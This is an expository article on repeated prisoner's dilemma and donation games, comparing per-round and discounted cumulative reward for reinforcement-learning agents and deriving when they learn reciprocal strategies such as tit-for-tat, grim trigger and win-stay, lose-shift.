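# Per-round and cumulative reward in repeated games, and when learning agents discover reciprocal strategies

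## Repeated games, reciprocal strategies and two ways of scoring a learner

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such games to study cooperation between parties whose interests partly conflict. When one of the players is a program that learns from experience, its trainer can score each move by the payoff from that round alone (per-round reward) or by the sum of the payoffs from that round onward (cumulative reward). This choice affects whether the program learns to reciprocate, that is, to make its cooperation depend on what its partner has done.

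Suppose a program plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. In each round, the two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In round one, the program defects, its partner cooperates, and the program gets 5 points. The trainer has to decide whether to score that move by those 5 points alone or to include the points the program gets in the next nine rounds.

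### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. Its payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, largely because the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his computer tournaments, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*

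In a single round, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator it earns 5 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The same result holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that a pair can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard values, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round for each player, while steady cooperation averages 3.

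Much of the mathematical literature uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator gives up c points to give the partner b points, with b greater than c; a defector does neither. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* sets out the payoffs, which in the notation above are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Defecting in this game always saves c, whereas in the standard prisoner's dilemma it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

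### Three reciprocal strategies

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies a move for every history the player might face. Three strategies recur in the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. It is named for an equivalent rule, under which the player repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

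The three are easy to tell apart against a partner that defects twice and then returns to cooperation (C stands for cooperate, D for defect, and win-stay, lose-shift here starts with C):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |

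All three respond to the first defection in round four. Tit-for-tat then copies the partner's previous move, grim trigger never cooperates again, and win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore does poorly against a partner that always defects, because it cooperates every other round and gets nothing for it.

The differences matter more when players make mistakes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and the two then take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, even rare errors lower such a pair's score in a long game to the average of the four payoffs, which is 2.25 points a round with the standard values. After the same mistake,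 two grim-trigger players fall into lasting defection. Two players of win-stay, lose-shift both defect once, then resume cooperation because their moves matched. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued for this strategy in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), which reports its unexpected success in simulated evolution.

### What a learning agent is, and what its score contains

A learning agent has to find any of these strategies through experience. It starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. If the agent sees only the previous round, its policy consists of four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of that round's four possible outcomes. After each move the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and an update rule adjusts the policy so that moves that score better become more frequent. This process is called reinforcement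 learning. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with natural selection and imitation, in which successful strategies spread through a population and no individual has to learn from its own play.

The update needs a score for each move, and per-round and cumulative reward score moves differently. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds. A program that always cooperates collects 30 points. One that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. One that defects only in the first round gets 5, then 0 when the partner retaliates, then 3 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 29. Per-round reward scores the opening defection at 5 and opening cooperation at 3, without counting later rounds. Under cumulative reward, the opening defection scores 29 or 14, depending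 on what the program does next, while steady cooperation scores 30.

Most learning algorithms allow for intermediate cases by means of a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that fixes the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The score of a move in round t is then

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the payoff in round t. At γ = 0 only the first term remains, and that is per-round reward. At γ = 1 the score is the plain sum. In between, the weights shrink geometrically: at γ = 0.9 a payoff nine rounds away still counts for about 39 per cent of its face value, and at γ = 0.2 it has all but vanished. For the ten rounds against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation scores 19.5 and steady defection 10.5 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.2 the order reverses, with 3.75 for cooperation and 5.25 for defection. The value of γ at which the order changes depends on the payoffs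 and on the partner; against grim trigger with the standard payoffs it is one half, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates.

Neither per-round nor cumulative reward includes the partner's payoff. A program with cumulative reward tries to score many points, not to outscore its partner. Axelrod ranked the fifteen programs in his first tournament by total points over all their matches, and tit-for-tat came first. Rapoport and colleagues ranked the same programs by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last with none, because it never defects more often than its partner and so cannot outscore it. The two rankings were essentially unrelated. Those programs had fixed strategies, but rewarding a learner for beating its partner would set it a different problem from the two considered here.

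### Scoring, delivery, length and memory

People often confuse three other features of a training set-up with which payoffs count. In the table, a program plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, and only one feature changes in each row.

| Feature | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Which payoffs count towards a move's score | The trainer credits an opening defection with its own 5 points, or with everything the program earns from then on. |
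| When the payoffs arrive | The program receives its points after every round, or receives all ten payoffs together at the end. |
| How long the game lasts | Both players know that round ten is the last, or each round leads to another with probability 0.9. |
| What the agent remembers | The program sees the previous round before it moves, or sees nothing. |

People most easily confuse scoring with the timing of rewards. A trainer can give a reward after every round and still score each move on the sum of what follows, as most reinforcement learning does. A trainer can also hold back all ten payoffs until the game is over and then match each one to its own round, which delays per-round reward without making it cumulative. If the program receives a single total instead of ten separate payoffs, it also has a harder problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier moves caused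 the result.

Knowing when a game will end can weaken players' reasons to cooperate. If both players know that round ten is the last, each has reason to defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish a defection. But then nothing that happens in round nine can influence round ten, so each has reason to defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, depends on each player being certain that the other reasons in the same way, which is a strong assumption. Against a program that always plays tit-for-tat, the best plan is to defect only in the last round, for a total of 32 points. Axelrod fixed matches at 200 rounds in his first tournament and let chance decide their length in the second, to reduce such end effects.

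When a repeated game ends at random, the continuation probability δ is the chance that another round follows the current one. At δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, but players never know that a round is the last. A payoff two rounds ahead arrives with probability δ², so a player who cares about the expected total gives it the same weight as if the game were certain to continue and payoffs were discounted by δ each round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats continuation probability and discounting as mathematically almost interchangeable. For a learner, however, the continuation probability is part of the game, while the discount factor γ is part of the scoring. The effective weight on the next round is their product, so a program with γ = 0 gives no weight to the future even if the game is certain to continue. Many game theorists also write δ for the discount factor, which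 can cause confusion.

Memory limits which strategies a program can represent. Tit-for-tat needs a record of the partner's last move. A program with no record must play the same way whether its partner cooperated or defected, even if its score counts rewards far into the future. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the cooperation rate in a repeated dilemma reflects the policy's memory and the discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm, and that comparing two algorithms means little if the memory or discount factor also differs. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* uses "memory" in another sense. Its players keep their strategies fixed during a game and revise them afterwards based on their payoffs. Memory here determines which payoffs count in the revision, so it is part of scoring.

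### Cooperation without reciprocity

A program that has learned to cooperate may still not have learned to reciprocate. For example, the program without memory that plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat can discover from cumulative reward that cooperating in every round brings 30 points, and it will then always cooperate. Only its partner is reciprocating. If the trainer swapped in a partner that always defects, the program would keep cooperating and earn nothing until further training changed its policy. Memory does not solve this problem. In the analysis by Geng and colleagues, agents see the previous round of a donation game, yet the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally whenever γ exceeds c/b.

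Cooperation can appear even where reciprocity is impossible. Geng and colleagues also studied a one-shot donation game, in which agents have no history to respond to and defection always earns a higher reward. Their agents normally chose the move with the higher estimated value, but made a random move with probability ε. When ε was below 1 − √(c/b), which is one half if the benefit b is four times the cost c, agents that started with sufficiently optimistic estimates settled into cooperating more often than they defected. As ε approached zero, the cooperation rate approached 100 per cent. The agents explored too little, trying the other move too rarely to correct a mistaken estimate. Someone who looked only at the cooperation rate could mistake this result for reciprocity.

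The test for reciprocity therefore compares p, the chance that the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, with q, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. A reciprocal strategy has p greater than q. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, while an unconditional cooperator has 1 for both. A worked example in the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* shows how little the overall cooperation rate reveals about reciprocity. One player has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and its partner has p = 0.7 and q = 0.1. Over a long game, the first cooperates in 9 out of 16 rounds and the second in 7 out of 16, but they are equally responsive to each other because p exceeds q by 0.6 for both. A player that ignored its partner and tossed a biased coin could match either rate.

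These two numbers completely describe a reactive strategy, which responds only to the partner's last move. Memory-one strategies can also respond to the player's own last move, and the test needs more care for them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) examines both kinds. The entries below are probabilities of cooperating.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
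|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift reciprocates perfectly after its own cooperation. After its own defection it does the reverse, defecting again on a partner that cooperated and cooperating with one that defected. If the partner chooses at random, these opposite responses cancel when all rounds are pooled, and a tester would find p and q both equal to one half, as for a coin-flipper. The tester therefore has to compare rounds in which the agent's own last move was the same. The comparison after the agent's own cooperation is the one that separates all three reciprocal strategies from the two unconditional ones.

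The tester also needs a partner that sometimes defects. If two trained agents cooperate in every round, their record provides no data for estimating q and looks the same whether they learned tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. A scripted partner that cooperates and defects at random lets the tester observe how an agent responds to each move. Many short matches work better than one long match because a grim-trigger player stops cooperating after the first defection and from then on looks like a player that always defects.

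## Mathematical analysis: one learner facing a fixed partner

The simplest case to analyse is a learner whose partner follows a fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat. The learner's moves may change what the partner does next, but not the rule it follows. For any such partner and any discount factor γ, one can calculate the learner's best reply, which is the policy with the highest expected score from every situation the game can reach. A scoring rule rewards this best reply whether or not a particular algorithm finds it.

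### With per-round reward, defection is always the best move

Set γ = 0, and let x be the probability that the partner cooperates in the coming round, given everything that has happened so far. The two players move simultaneously, so the learner's choice can't affect x. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: xR + (1 − x)S

defect: xT + (1 − x)P

and the advantage of defecting is the difference between them:

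x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so this is positive for every x from 0 to 1. It equals 1 + x points when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and it equals c in the donation game.

The proof holds whatever strategy the partner uses. Tit-for-tat, a coin toss or a rule based on the entire history changes only x. A longer memory may let the learner predict x more accurately, but no value of x favours cooperation. More training improves the learner's estimates of the two payoffs without changing which is larger. The cooperation that Geng and colleagues found in a one-shot game came from too little exploration, not from the scoring.

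Jones and Zhang (2004), in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*, worked out the best replies to all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. When γ is positive but small enough, the best reply to every one of them is still to defect in every situation. Against nine of them, this is the best reply at every γ below 1, including against the two unconditional strategies and one that repeats its own last move forever. Giving weight to later rounds is therefore necessary but not sufficient for cooperation to be a best reply.

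### A tit-for-tat partner

Tit-for-tat is one of the seven strategies against which cooperation can be worthwhile. Its next move depends only on the learner's last move, so the learner has two situations to plan for, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. With two possible moves in each, the learner has four deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal by a standard theorem that Jones and Zhang use. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so two of the four policies produce the same unbroken cooperation, which leaves three plans to compare. In an endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they score as follows.

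| Plan | Payoffs | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − γ) |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − γ²) |

The totals are easier to compare when each is multiplied by 1 − γ², which gives 3 + 3γ for cooperation, 5 + γ − 4γ² for defection, and 5 for alternation. Alternation beats defection when 4γ² exceeds γ, that is, when γ is above 1/4. Cooperation beats alternation when 3γ exceeds 2, that is, when γ is above 2/3. The best reply is therefore to always defect when γ is below 1/4, to alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when it is above 2/3.

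Both thresholds come from comparing two adjacent rounds. When the partner is about to cooperate, a learner that defects once gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round, when it must accept 0 instead of 3 to restore cooperation. Defecting is worthwhile if 2 exceeds 3γ. When the partner is about to defect, a learner that cooperates loses 1 point now (0 instead of 1) but gains 4 in the next round, when it can defect against a cooperating partner for 5 points instead of 1. Cooperating is worthwhile if 4γ exceeds 1.

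A few values of γ confirm the ranges:

| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

At γ = 0.5, steady cooperation and steady defection earn the same return, but alternating between the two earns more. Comparing only the steady plans would therefore give the wrong threshold for cooperation, γ = 0.5.

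*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) derives the general formulas. If T + S exceeds R + P, as it does here, the thresholds are (P − S)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). If T + S is less than R + P, alternation is never the best reply.

Alternation can also look like reciprocity. In the middle range, the learner's policy is to do the opposite of its own last move, regardless of what its partner did. But against tit-for-tat, this means the learner cooperates after every cooperation by its partner and defects after every defection, exactly as a reciprocal strategy would. Pairing the learner with a partner that moves at random would quickly reveal the difference.

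### The best reply to a reciprocal partner need not be reciprocal

Above 2/3, the learner's best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation. Tit-for-tat does less well because a best reply has to be optimal after every possible history, including one in which the learner has just defected on a cooperating partner. Usui and Ueda show that if the learner plays tit-for-tat from there, the two take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. If it simply cooperates, it gets 0 once and 3 in every later round. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, trained a program against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, letting it see only the previous round. As this analysis predicts, the program learned to cooperate whatever had happened in that round.

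A reciprocal strategy is the best reply to some other partners. Usui and Ueda also solved the problem for grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. The table shows the results of their formulas for the standard payoffs and for the payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 from their simulations.

| Partner | Threshold, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Threshold, payoffs 6, 4, 1, 0 | Best reply above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
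| Grim trigger | 1/2 | 2/5 | Grim trigger |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | 1/2 | Always cooperate |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | None below 1 | 2/3 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The threshold falls as the punishment becomes harsher. Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so it can deter a fairly short-sighted learner. Win-stay, lose-shift resumes cooperation after one round of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, a learner that always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first, so any discounting favours defection.

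A best reply can be hard to discover even against a fixed partner. Usui and Ueda tested their results with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the score of each move in each situation. Against grim trigger at γ = 0.2, well below the threshold of 2/5, the learner should have ended up always defecting, but it learned grim trigger instead. After the learner's first defection, the partner never cooperated again, so the learner could update its estimate for defecting on a cooperating partner only once in a game. When the partner made a mistake in 1 per cent of its moves, cooperation could restart, and the learner then learned to always defect, as predicted.

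### Partners that respond less strongly

Tit-for-tat responds as strongly as a partner can. To analyse weaker responses, take a donation game and a partner that cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. One act of cooperation affects the learner's score in two places. It costs c in the current round, and it raises the chance of receiving b in the next round from q to p. The partner looks no further back than one round, so there are no other effects. The learner's score therefore changes by

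−c + γ(p − q)b

whatever it did earlier and whatever it does later. Cooperating pays exactly when γ(p − q)b exceeds c.

This condition is the same in every round, so if the learner gains by cooperating in one round, it also gains by cooperating in all of them. In the donation game, both of Usui and Ueda's thresholds against tit-for-tat equal c/b, so the alternating range disappears.

Whether the learner should cooperate depends on the difference between p and q, not on how often the partner cooperates. When b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating with tit-for-tat, for which the difference is 1, earns more than defecting if γ is above 1/3. For both players in the worked example from *Direct Reciprocity*, the difference is 0.6, so cooperating with either of them earns more if γ is above 5/9. Against a partner that always cooperates, the difference is zero, and the learner does best to defect and collect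 3 points every round. A long horizon doesn't change this, because cooperating brings no later reward. Even at γ = 1, the learner has no reason to cooperate with a partner whose difference is 1/3 or less.

The discount factor therefore determines how many partners are worth cooperating with. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, use the term "cooperation rewarding zone" for the set of partner strategies against which always cooperating is the best response. Suppose that b is five times c and that p and q are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. By the condition above, 32 per cent of partners are in the zone at γ = 1, 18 per cent at γ = 0.5, and none at γ = 0.2.

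The same condition limits how forgiving a cooperative partner can be. When the game continues with probability δ and there is no other discounting, Pal and colleagues find that a partner that always returns cooperation (p = 1) can sustain cooperation only if it forgives defections with probability q no greater than 1 − c/(bδ). If b is 1.5 times c, the partner can forgive about 17 per cent of defections at δ = 0.8 and 33 per cent at δ = 0.99, but if δ is below 2/3, even a partner that never forgives can't make cooperation pay. The benefit must also exceed the cost, because, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes, no strategy of any memory length can make cooperation a best reply when b = c.

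A learner can exploit partners with longer memories in subtler ways. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row, so a learner that alternates between cooperation and defection never triggers that response. With b = 3 and c = 1, alternating averages 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation brings 2. A learner with undiscounted cumulative reward therefore has good reason to exploit this partner. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* derives how strongly a partner must respond to prevent this. If the partner counts the learner's defections over the last n rounds, each defection must lower the partner's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb), which is one sixth for a two-round memory and the same b and c.

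A learner that already knows its partner's strategy gains nothing from remembering more than its partner does. Jones and Zhang prove that if the partner acts only on the last n rounds, some best reply also uses only those n rounds. If the partner responds only to the learner's moves, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* shows that such a learner needs to remember only its own moves. A learner that still has to identify the strategy from play may well benefit from a longer record, as Jones and Zhang acknowledge.

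### A known last round

Suppose the learner plays ten undiscounted rounds against tit-for-tat, with the standard payoffs, and knows which round is last. Its best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 it would get by cooperating in every round.

Working backwards shows why the learner should defect only in round ten, the known last round. Defection in that round earns 5 if the partner is about to cooperate and 1 if it is about to defect. Cooperating in round nine is therefore worth 4 points in round ten, while defecting in round nine gains only 2. In each earlier round, a defection gains 2 points and loses 3 later.

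Only a learner that can identify round ten can make that move. A program whose only input is the previous round's outcome can't distinguish round ten from round five after steady cooperation. If it defects whenever both players have just cooperated, it will do so long before the end. Its best deterministic policy is to cooperate throughout, which earns 30 points.

If the partner is also an optimiser, backward induction applies and both players defect in all ten rounds. Cooperating in round nine was worth 4 points against tit-for-tat but is now worth nothing, because the partner will defect in round ten regardless. Both players always defecting is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the finite game, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other after every possible history.

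In the last round of a ten-round game, tit-for-tat still copies its partner's move from round nine, although an optimiser in its place would not respond to that move. This fixed response sustains cooperation. Over 100 rounds, universal defection gives each player 100 points. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) calculates that two tit-for-tat players already have 297 points each before the last round, the only one in which either could gain by departing from the strategy. The same paper reports that people in experiments don't follow the equilibrium. They cooperate more at the start when the game is longer, and less as the end approaches.

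### Random endings and the folk theorem

When a game ends at random, players have no known final round from which to start backward induction. As *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains, every round offers the same prospects as the one before, and a defection always risks retaliation. Jiralerspong and Gidel recommend random lengths for this reason when training programs on such games. Players who know an upper limit on the number of rounds can still reason backward from it, because a game that reaches the limit has a known last round.

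A random ending makes cooperation possible, but only if the game is long enough on average. Against tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs, the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 now apply to the product γδ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, games last two rounds on average, and a learner does best to alternate. Steady cooperation at γ = 1 requires an average of more than three rounds. With γ = 0.7, a learner does best to alternate even at δ = 0.9, since the product is only 0.63.

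For two players who both choose their strategies, the general result is the folk theorem. Each player has a payoff it can secure whatever the other does. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this is 1 point a round, from always defecting. According to the theorem, any pair of average payoffs can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium if the players can produce it together, it gives each of them more than this secure payoff, and they give enough weight to the future. In the simplest construction, which resembles grim trigger, the players follow an agreed pattern of moves, and any departure from it leads to permanent defection.

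Mutual cooperation at 3 points each is one such outcome, but there are many others, including some very unequal ones. If one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round, they average 1.5 and 4 points a round respectively. The exploited player still gets more than the 1 point a round that permanent defection would bring, and if γ is above about 0.84, neither player gains by breaking the pattern. A long horizon therefore makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily fair or likely.

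Jones and Zhang conclude that the theorem seems to make subgame perfect equilibrium almost useless for predicting real behaviour, because so many outcomes satisfy it. They conjecture that most human interactions settle on the equilibria with the simplest strategies, which would reduce the number of plausible outcomes. But simplicity doesn't favour cooperation, because no strategy is simpler than always defecting. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that always defecting is also an equilibrium at every γ between 0 and 1. When γ is high enough, it coexists with the cooperative equilibrium of win-stay, lose-shift.

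The folk theorem doesn't explain how players reach any of these equilibria. Pal and colleagues warn that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't guarantee that individuals will learn to use it. A learner improves its policy against its current partner, and if that partner always defects, the best reply at any γ is to defect too. Whether two learners can escape mutual defection depends on how each responds to changes in the other.

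## Mathematical analysis: partners that learn at the same time

When both players are learning, each is adapting to a strategy that keeps changing. A reciprocal strategy may be worth keeping once both players use it, but they may not reach it if each improves its own score one step at a time. The obstacle appears at the start of training, when neither player's moves depend on the other's earlier moves.

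Suppose two programs play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each learns from cumulative reward with γ = 0.9. Each sees the previous round but initially cooperates with probability one half regardless of what happened. A program that cooperates loses 1 point now and gains nothing later, because its partner is equally likely to cooperate next round either way. By the condition for a fixed partner, cooperating would increase a program's cumulative reward only if it raised the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.37. Each program therefore learns to cooperate less, just as it would with per-round reward.

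Either program could give its partner a reason to cooperate by becoming responsive, which means cooperating more often after the partner has cooperated. But this lowers the program's own score if the partner is unresponsive. The program would benefit only after the partner had learned to cooperate in response. A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for this benefit, however many rounds its score covers.

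Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a general rule for learners that adjust p and q, their chances of cooperating after the partner cooperates and after it defects. In a long donation game without discounting, a learner gains by raising both numbers if its partner's p − q exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for a fixed partner, and by lowering both if p − q is below it. A learner with a weakly responsive partner therefore becomes both less willing to return cooperation and less forgiving.

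### Which strategies are stable once both players use them

Geng and colleagues analysed two Q-learners that play a donation game and remember only the previous round. After each move, a Q-learner shifts its estimate of that move's score in that situation towards the payoff it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next situation.

A strategy shared by both learners is stable if small disturbances to their estimates die away. Geng and colleagues prove that this happens when the strategy's prescribed move scores strictly higher than the alternative in each of the four possible situations, assuming both players follow the strategy afterwards. Small errors in the estimates then don't change either player's usual choice, so each learner in effect faces a fixed partner and its estimates settle at the correct values. The table gives the results when exploration is rare. The last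 column uses the formulas of Usui and Ueda, who studied players that take turns learning and checked all sixteen deterministic strategies with one round of memory.

| Strategy used by both players | Donation game | With b = 3, c = 1 | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Stable at every γ | Every γ | Every γ |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 | γ > 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 | Never |
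| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never | Never |
| Always cooperate | Never | Never | Never |

At γ = 0, only always defecting is stable. A larger γ adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one.

The condition for win-stay, lose-shift follows from a single deviation. Take two players of this strategy who have been cooperating, and suppose that one defects once and then returns to the strategy. In the round of the deviation, it gets T instead of R. Because the two moves differed, both players defect in the next round and get P instead of R. Those moves match, so both cooperate from then on. The deviating player has gained T − R now and lost R − P one round later. The deviation doesn't pay if γ(R − P) exceeds T − R, that is, if

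γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the donation game, T − R is c and R − P is b − c, so γ must be above c/(b − c). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both differences are 2, so γ would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

The other situations add no further condition. After mutual defection, both players are about to cooperate, so the comparison is the same. After a round with different moves, the partner is about to defect, so a player that cooperated would get S instead of P and delay the return to mutual cooperation by a round.

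Tit-for-tat fails because, as with a fixed partner, the best reply to it in the donation game is to always cooperate or always defect, depending on γ.

Exploration changes the thresholds. For win-stay, lose-shift with b = 3 and c = 1, the formula of Geng and colleagues gives a minimum γ of 0.5 without exploration, about 0.65 when learners choose at random in 10 per cent of rounds, and about 0.89 at 20 per cent. Above about 23 per cent, the strategy is not stable at any γ.

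Grim trigger also has an upper limit on γ. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1 per cent exploration, it is stable only when γ is between about 0.20 and 0.985. The upper limit exists because a grim-trigger partner still cooperates occasionally by accident after cooperation has broken down. If the learner happens to cooperate in the same round, both start cooperating again, possibly for a long time. A learner with γ close to 1 values that prospect enough to keep giving up c for it, so it stops defecting after a breakdown, as grim trigger requires it to do.

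### How often selfish learners reach cooperation

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) measures how often two learners reach cooperation if each tries only to increase its own payoff from the whole repeated game. After each game, a learner considers a slightly altered version of its strategy and adopts it if it would earn more against the partner's current strategy. The strategies use one round of memory, so all the strategies in the table above are available.

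In simulations of 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, b = 2 and c = 1, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation. Even fewer settled into taking turns, and the vast majority ended in mutual defection. The payoffs may be partly responsible, since c/(b − c) equals 1, which rules out win-stay, lose-shift. Pairs cooperated more often when the benefit was larger relative to the cost, but when both learners started by always defecting, they kept defecting whatever the ratio.

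McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two selfish learners. The new learner's objective was to raise the pair's combined payoff when the two players were earning similar amounts, and to reduce the difference between their payoffs when they weren't. Most pairs ended up cooperating, even at low ratios of benefit to cost, and they reliably escaped from mutual defection.

The escape begins when the replacement cooperates occasionally, lowering its own payoff, because this raises the combined payoff. It can then make its cooperation depend on the selfish learner's moves, so that cooperating becomes the selfish learner's best reply. The selfish learner then cooperates more. The selfish learner's scoring hasn't changed, so it had kept defecting because it lacked a responsive partner. But this experiment doesn't compare per-round with cumulative reward, because the replacement's score also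 includes the other player's payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues also let players switch between such a learning rule and selfish learning, according to how successful each had been. Selfish learning did better if players changed rules about as quickly as strategies, but the other rule regularly displaced it if they changed rules more slowly. This fits the way the pair escapes defection, since the player that starts cooperating loses points until its partner has had time to adapt.

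### A route from mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can make this escape while counting only their own payoffs. Their result concerns self-play, in which both players choose their moves from the same table of estimates. The players start by always defecting, with mutual defection as the previous round. The theorem also requires γ to be above the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift, and the starting estimates to be optimistic, within certain limits.

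With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 0 points and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 20. The two estimates that matter most are for cooperating after mutual defection, which must start between 0 and about 9.5, and for cooperating after mutual cooperation, which must start between about 9.5 and 20. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also start above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Suppose the two estimates for cooperating start at 5 and 15, and the corresponding estimates for defecting start higher, at 8 and 17. Without exploration, learning then proceeds as follows.

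1. Both players defect in every round and get nothing. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 8 towards 0. When it drops below 5, both start cooperating after mutual defection.

2. They now alternate, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 17 towards 9.5, which is the value of this alternation. When it drops below 15, both start cooperating after mutual cooperation as well.

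3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises from 15 towards 20. Neither has any reason to change again.

The players' strategy is now win-stay, lose-shift. The starting estimates made untried cooperation look better than the defection the players were experiencing, but were low enough that the reward from actually cooperating exceeded them. In the simulations of Bertrand and colleagues, the players didn't reach win-stay, lose-shift when any one of the theorem's assumptions about these estimates was violated. With γ = 0, no value of the first estimate meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem can't apply to per-round reward.

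Self-play matters just as much. Because both players use the same estimates, they always switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither ever cooperates alone. With separate learners whose estimates differ, the first to try cooperation could meet a defector, get −1 and stop cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis, although they cite earlier simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time.

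Without exploration, the players learn only part of win-stay, lose-shift. Their moves always match, so they never update their estimates for situations that follow differing moves. Training teaches them to cooperate after matching moves. They would defect after differing moves, and so punish a defection, only because they began as players who always defect.

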